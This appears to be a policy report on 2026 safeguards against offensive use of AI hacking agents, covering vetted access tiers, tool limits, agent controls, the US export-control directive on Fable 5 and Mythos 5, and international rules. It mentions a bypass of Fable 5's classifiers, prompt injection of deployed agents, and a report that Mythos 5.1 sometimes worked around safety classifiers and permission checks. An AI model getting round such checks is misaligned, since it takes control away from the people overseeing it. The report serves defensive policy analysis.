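Anthropic's tiered access began with Project Glasswing in April 2026, when the company gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix important software before attackers obtained similar models. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access.

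Restricting access to Glasswing's 200 or so partners makes it easier to check them and protect the model, but it leaves out most defenders. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the partners make up about one in a thousand.

When Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for critical infrastructure and open-source software in October, it admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws has not been enough because, although partners can use Mythos to draft patches, people still have to check the reports, agree on fixes and install them.

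Glasswing was always a way to gain time, because the access limits don't cover other companies' models. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Glasswing partners the same model without the cyber restrictions, under the name Mythos 5. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. At the launch, it said its safeguards had become strong enough. The short interval is a reason to rely more on the later outside tests than on the launch announcement.

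This design lets ordinary users use the model's general abilities while giving only vetted users its full hacking skills. But Fable still has those skills. Someone who gets past the classifiers or steals a Mythos account gets a much more capable hacking tool than if Anthropic had released a weaker model.

Anthropic also sells some of Mythos's results without giving customers direct use of the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's Claude Security product scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch, and the customer cannot tell Mythos to write an exploit.

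This is one of the more promising safeguards because it blocks few legitimate requests and reaches many defenders. All of Anthropic's large business customers can use it. The main remaining risk is that an attacker could use a list of unfixed flaws, particularly if the flaws are in open-source code that many other organisations run.

### Checking who the user is

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, which is why many professionals need one of these levels. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants.

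| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

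Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their registration details, and those that want Red Team Access need further proof, such as professional accreditation or evidence of earlier tests. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

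These checks are much better at verifying the tester's identity than the target's consent. Applicants from in-house and government teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but they provide this confirmation themselves. A service could ask the target's owner to prove consent directly, which would be easy for a public website but much harder for the thousands of machines inside a company.

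Vetting should stop most criminals and hurried impostors. It is less likely to stop an intelligence service, which could set up or buy a genuine testing company and wait until it had a track record. Vetting would still expose such a company to monitoring, and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time.

Because a state could also steal a verified customer's access, Anthropic requires extra security from these customers. Programs that connect to Claude with a key must get a new one at least every seven days, and from 15 December even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. For Red Team Access, customers must also use devices they control, restrict outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff.

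The restrictions heavily affect freelance penetration testers, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. The safeguards may still block approved users by mistake. Security firms need separate approval before they use the programme for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. Excluding these products makes it harder for an attacker to get access through a reseller, but it also prevents companies from using the programme to offer small organisations a testing agent that those organisations can direct.

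#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI put more weight on verifying users from an early stage. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. In April the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is more permissive for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, at a time when Anthropic had about 50 partners for Mythos Preview.

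Vetted users of GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals from classifiers, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could cause real harm. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK and US government testing institutes so they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

Wider access helps more defenders but gives impostors more chances to get in. OpenAI's approach is better if most of the benefit comes from small teams that would never qualify for a programme like Glasswing, and worse if admitting a few impostors can cause great damage. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI by accepting individuals and setting a two-day target for basic access.

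In April 2025, Google gave selected organisations and professionals access to Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, for research. This offer covered only one specialised model, so it was narrower than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which vet people who want to use their main models for security work.

### Limits built into tools

Makers of penetration-testing agents can build limits into the scaffold. It may block contact with any machine outside an agreed list, require approval before the agent runs an exploit, and log everything the agent does. These features help honest testers, because a mistyped network address could otherwise send the agent to a stranger's server, and a log shows the client what happened if a system fails.

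Anyone who has the code can remove the approval step and the log as easily as the list of permitted machines. These edits are routine for a competent programmer, and once one person has made them, others can copy the altered version. Attackers may not need to edit the tool at all, because an approval step works just as well for a spy who wants to supervise the agent, as Vapor Panda's operator did.

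Logs can help investigators, as Vapor Panda's exposed transcripts did, but a more careful group would store them somewhere private or erase them.

Licence terms have even less effect on states. A stricter licence would have given ARTEX's author a legal claim like the one Fortra used against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to obey another country's court.

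The same limits are much stronger when the toolmaker runs the agent on its own servers. A customer who can only submit a target and receive a report can't remove the check on that target. The maker can also keep the log and suspend the account. However, honest users can't inspect or change the tool, and they have to trust the maker with their data. Hosting the agent this way also doesn't restrict existing copies of open-source agents, such as those that remained after ARTEX was withdrawn.

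### Controls on deployed agents

An organisation that runs a defensive agent needs to prevent intruders from turning it against the organisation, as happened with an internal AI tool in the Binance theft. In May 2026, CISA and its counterparts warned about agents' internal permissions. The most direct response is to give an agent only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. For example, an agent that sorts alerts needs to read logs but not to reset passwords.

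Permissions should also expire. Under a rule like Anthropic's seven-day limit, the 2022 keys that Vapor Panda used against a Greek government body would have been useless years before the attack. The limit on outgoing connections is equally relevant to agents, because an attacker who hijacks an agent will find it harder to extract stolen data if the agent can reach only approved addresses.

Limiting an agent's privileges is especially important because developers have not solved prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 resisted planted instructions better than its earlier models on an outside benchmark. But even a very resistant agent may eventually obey a planted instruction, and its permissions then determine how much damage it can do. However, an agent with narrow permissions may be unable to contain an intrusion that spreads beyond its part of the network.

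#### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve serious actions gives the organisation a chance to catch a hijacked or mistaken agent, but only if that person has time to think about each request. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly seven hours. A busy employee will probably start approving requests without reading them.

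Approval can also be too slow. A request sent to an analyst at night could easily wait longer than the 12 minutes the agent in the Dutch institute's case needed to take over a machine. One compromise is to let the agent take small, reversible steps alone, such as disconnecting one laptop, and to require approval for actions that could stop a hospital's records system or delete data. But an intruder could use the permitted steps to cause disruption, so the organisation also needs to limit how many of these steps the agent can take in a given period.

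#### A reliable stop

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations have ways to override or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. A hijacked agent may ignore a typed instruction to stop, so a more reliable method is to cancel its passwords and keys, cut its connections and shut down any other agents it has started. The tools for doing this have to run on systems that the agent can't change.

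Evidence from Anthropic supports this separation. Its internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 rarely worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rarely started other agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model did it to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 cases.

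A shutdown control can also leave the network unprotected. An intruder who takes it over can switch off the defensive agent just before an attack, and an operator may use it during a false alarm. Organisations therefore need to protect the control as carefully as any administrator's account and have people ready to take over the agent's work.

### The safeguards and the four routes

Safeguards on hosted models may indirectly affect open-weight models by slowing distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. Fable's classifiers also look for distillation. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities in this way, and it worries that other developers could release the resulting models without safeguards. Blocking distillation cannot affect a model that people have already downloaded.

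| Route to offensive use | Safeguards that reach it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a published agent | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans, if the copy uses a hosted model | Attackers can remove the tool's own limits and switch to another model |
| Renting a hosted model under a false claim of permission | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, bans and identity checks | Weaker fallback models, front companies, stolen accounts and less careful developers |
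| Taking over an agent inside the victim's network | Limited privileges, human approval, logs and a separate stop | Whatever the agent may do without approval |
| Building a new agent on an open-weight model | Trained refusals, until someone removes them, and limits on distillation | Almost all uses, because no developer can watch the model or cut it off |

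## What export controls and government policy have achieved

Governments have powers that developers lack, such as blocking a sale or punishing a company that ignores an order. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model. The controls lasted 18 days. An earlier attempt to control hacking software, which began in 2013, took more than eight years to reach US law.

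### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials on 11 June. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the White House asked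 the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 pm. Its other models stayed available.

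On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July, the day after the department lifted all the controls.

In exchange, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it saw, and to help work out standards for later models. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. By then it had added the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Some of these promises extended existing work, since Anthropic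 and the government had been testing models together for nearly two years.

### The two sides' accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had shown the government a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another official told Axios that the government did not regard competing models as national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos.

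Anthropic says the government called at 1 pm on the Friday, gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but through a process that protects against arbitrary decisions.

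Accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic had, and no public record settles the matter. Officials told Axios that they had spoken to the company for hours early that Friday. The two sides' claims about the bypass itself are easier to reconcile, because the NSA may be right that the safeguards could fail even if Anthropic is right that this particular failure gave an attacker little.

Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the second point, though much of it comes from the company's own tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. But officials had to decide within about a day. They had a warning from a company with a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success, and they could not be sure that the bypass would remain narrow.

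Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the controls, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them.

#### The suspected Chinese access

Officials may also have suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the decision who said that it rested partly on this suspicion. Nobody has publicly identified the group or explained how it got in. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised the subject in their talks about the bypass.

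Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, the firm named in some reports, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

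If this was the main concern, the directive was a blunt response. A spy with access to a Mythos partner's account would not have needed to bypass Fable's safeguards, and the government could have asked Anthropic to suspend the suspect accounts, as it had done before.

### Deemed exports

The directive covered people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as exporting it to their home country. For example, if a company in California shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

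It is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as receiving technology, because the user gets answers to prompts but never sees the model's parameters or source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

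Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible replies. One is that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities through distillation. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rule on deemed exports excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly recover the source code from them. Rozenshtein considers it more promising to argue that some of the model's answers might contain information needed to build controlled hacking tools. That would justify controls on certain answers more easily than a ban on all foreign users.

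The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied the directive to every foreigner. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### What the controls denied to hostile states

The episode is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model switched off quickly. The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter. A spy using Fable 5 through a false identity or a stolen account would have lost access along with everyone else.

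There is no public evidence that this happened to any hostile state. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, and the directive left its older models running. GTG-1002, the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, had used a much earlier version of Claude. A US order to Anthropic also could not have cut off access to Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration.

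Export controls depend on a company that can refuse a customer. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model or a published agent, regulators have no supplier they can order to withhold it. US export rules also exempt widely distributed software, and US courts have treated published code as protected speech. Even without these limits, a US regulator would have had little power over ARTEX, whose author is Chinese.

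ARTEX came out 26 days after the controls ended. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on DeepSeek, so a permanent ban on Fable 5 would probably have made little difference to that campaign.

Controls could achieve more while a hosted model is far more capable than any model a state can download, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. If open-weight developers need four to seven months to catch up, as AISI estimated for earlier models, denying hostile states access would give defenders about that much time. Defenders would have to use it to fix software, which is easier if they can use the model too.

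### What the shutdown cost defenders

Anthropic's approved partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore the foreign partners' access. The loss probably delayed only a modest number of patches, because the directive did not cover Mythos Preview and maintainers already had more reported flaws than they could fix.

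Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might send requests to the suspended models, and to find out which foreign employees could use those models. A security team that had built its response to intrusions around Fable 5 would have had to do this while also finding a replacement. Moussouris was more concerned about the precedent. She thought Amazon's researchers had obtained the kind of help that every model needs to give defenders.

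The directive treated allies the same as adversaries. Fortune (2026) describes the European reaction under the heading "A wake-up call", and *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that such limits give other countries a strong incentive to develop their own leading models. Having their own models would protect these countries from a decision in Washington, but it would also leave more companies with dangerous models to secure, some with less experience than Anthropic.

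The directive also mattered for other developers. The day after Anthropic received it, Axios quoted one person who called it a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to cross the White House. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A wider release followed in July. A short delay for testing might be worthwhile, but developers would need to know what they had to prove, and in June no published standard specified this.

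### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls among exporting countries on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to these controls, meaning software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections in order to take data or change how programs run. They wanted to keep hacking and surveillance tools from people who would abuse them.

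As the law firm Wiggin and Dana explains, the members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and communicate with intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the technology for developing it, which could include technical knowledge. A commercial penetration-testing platform has many of the same functions as a spyware vendor's control system, so there was a risk that the rules would cover both.

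In the United States the controls had no legal force until the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote them into its regulations. Security companies and researchers objected strongly to the proposal it published on 20 May 2015. Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec wrote that the proposal wrongly treated all such products as hacking tools with nefarious uses, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal*. Another objection was that the rule would leave network operators unable to see the attacks it was meant to prevent.

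Researchers feared that they might need a licence to tell a foreign software maker about a flaw. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) noted that the British version of the controls did not restrict vulnerability reporting, while the US proposal could be read to include it. The problem therefore came partly from the US drafting, but the international definition was also broad enough to cover ordinary building blocks of security research.

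The US government renegotiated the controls with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a new rule in October 2021 with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports, and the final version took effect on 26 May 2022. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that the exception could cover most countries but depended so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow set of exports.

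The exemptions protect useful work, but they depend on knowing why someone wants a tool or a piece of information. The same problem arises when Anthropic's classifiers screen requests to write an exploit. Export officials have weeks to examine an application, while classifiers must screen a request almost immediately.

It is hard to tell whether the controls kept capability from hostile states. Judging by Google's zero-day figures for 2025, commercial spyware vendors continued to prosper, though they might have sold more to abusive governments without the controls. The precedent is discouraging for AI agents, because spies can be using a scaffold about two months after its release. The arrangement also generally exempts software freely available to the public, and China is not a member.

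### Governments as users

The US government, which restricted Fable 5, also wants to use AI agents. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on 6 March 2026, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand "network defense and disruption". It also commits the government to using its full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations, and to giving companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks.

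"Disruption" could mean taking over a criminal group's servers or damaging a foreign military's computers. Either would require agents that can break into systems without the owners' consent, so the strategy openly supports offensive use. It gives no budget or timetable and names no system. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each of the strategy's six parts resembles earlier policy. The strategy is good evidence of what the government intends, but it doesn't show that US agencies have already attacked anyone with an AI agent.

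The executive order of 2 June put more weight on defence. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it told agencies to prioritise protecting military, national security and civilian government systems. It also set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has agreed to join. The clearinghouse could speed up repairs, but it would also hold a list of unfixed flaws that any intelligence service, including an American one, would want.

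#### China, Russia and other states

There is much better evidence that Chinese state-linked groups use AI in attacks than that China has an official programme for doing so. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Anthropic have all tied AI-driven intrusions to such groups, and Google found one building its own attack framework. These reports contain little information about who ordered the work, how much it cost or whether the groups share tools. Most of the groups used a free agent that anyone could download, which is as consistent with teams experimenting by themselves as with a central programme.

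China has also invested in the underlying skills. Since 2017 it has held contests, modelled on DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which software finds and repairs flaws automatically. A 2021 regulation requires makers of software and network equipment to report vulnerabilities to a government ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. A flaw-finding agent that a Chinese company runs purely for defence could therefore supply the state with vulnerabilities without being repurposed. Outsiders cannot easily confirm whether Chinese intelligence services use these reports.

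The evidence on Russia is weaker. In July 2025 Ukraine's national incident response team described malware that used a language model to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group within Russian military intelligence. This is a state use of AI, but the malware was not an autonomous agent. Google's exploit_agent was far more autonomous, but its only reported link to Russia is its users' language.

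The evidence that North Korea uses ARTEX comes mainly from Microsoft's list, and reports on Iran describe help with reconnaissance and phishing. None of these governments has published a strategy as explicit as the American one about using agents for disruption. Secrecy could easily explain the difference, so comparing published documents may exaggerate the American lead.

### Chip controls, sanctions and international rules

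Controls on advanced chips affect cyber agents indirectly. On 15 November 2026 the US government issued a rule to stop customers in restricted countries from evading existing limits by renting chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI, announced the rule. It could make training the next generation of open-weight models slower and more expensive for Chinese companies.

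Chip controls will do much less to stop attacks that use existing models. The planning agents in one of Vapor Panda's intrusions could have run on a DeepSeek model for about $17, and an intelligence service can get that much computing power under almost any chip controls.

Sanctions apply to people and companies, so they can be used against attackers regardless of the tools involved. In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, Sichuan Juxinhe, for its part in Salt Typhoon's intrusions. In November 2026, Microsoft listed Salt Typhoon among the users of ARTEX. The sanctions did not stop the group, though they may have made it harder for the company to do business abroad. Sanctions also require firm attribution, which will be harder to get if more groups use the same agents.

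Anthropic's June promises can take effect sooner than a law and are easier to change, but they cover only one developer of hosted models. The company wants binding rules for all leading developers, and at the G7 summit in June Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

The international rules on state hacking are voluntary. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure that another country's public depends on. This rule applies whether a person or an agent carries out the attack, but it does not prohibit ordinary espionage, which accounts for most of the reported state use of ARTEX. Britain and France have also led talks on commercial hacking tools since 2024, which produced a voluntary code for governments in 2025. That code relies on governments' influence over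 vendors, so it has little effect on an agent that is free and has no vendor.

A treaty that banned offensive agents would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could keep a copy of an agent on an ordinary server and call it a penetration-testing tool. Governments could more easily agree not to use agents against certain targets, such as hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons, because a violation would at least leave a victim who could report it.
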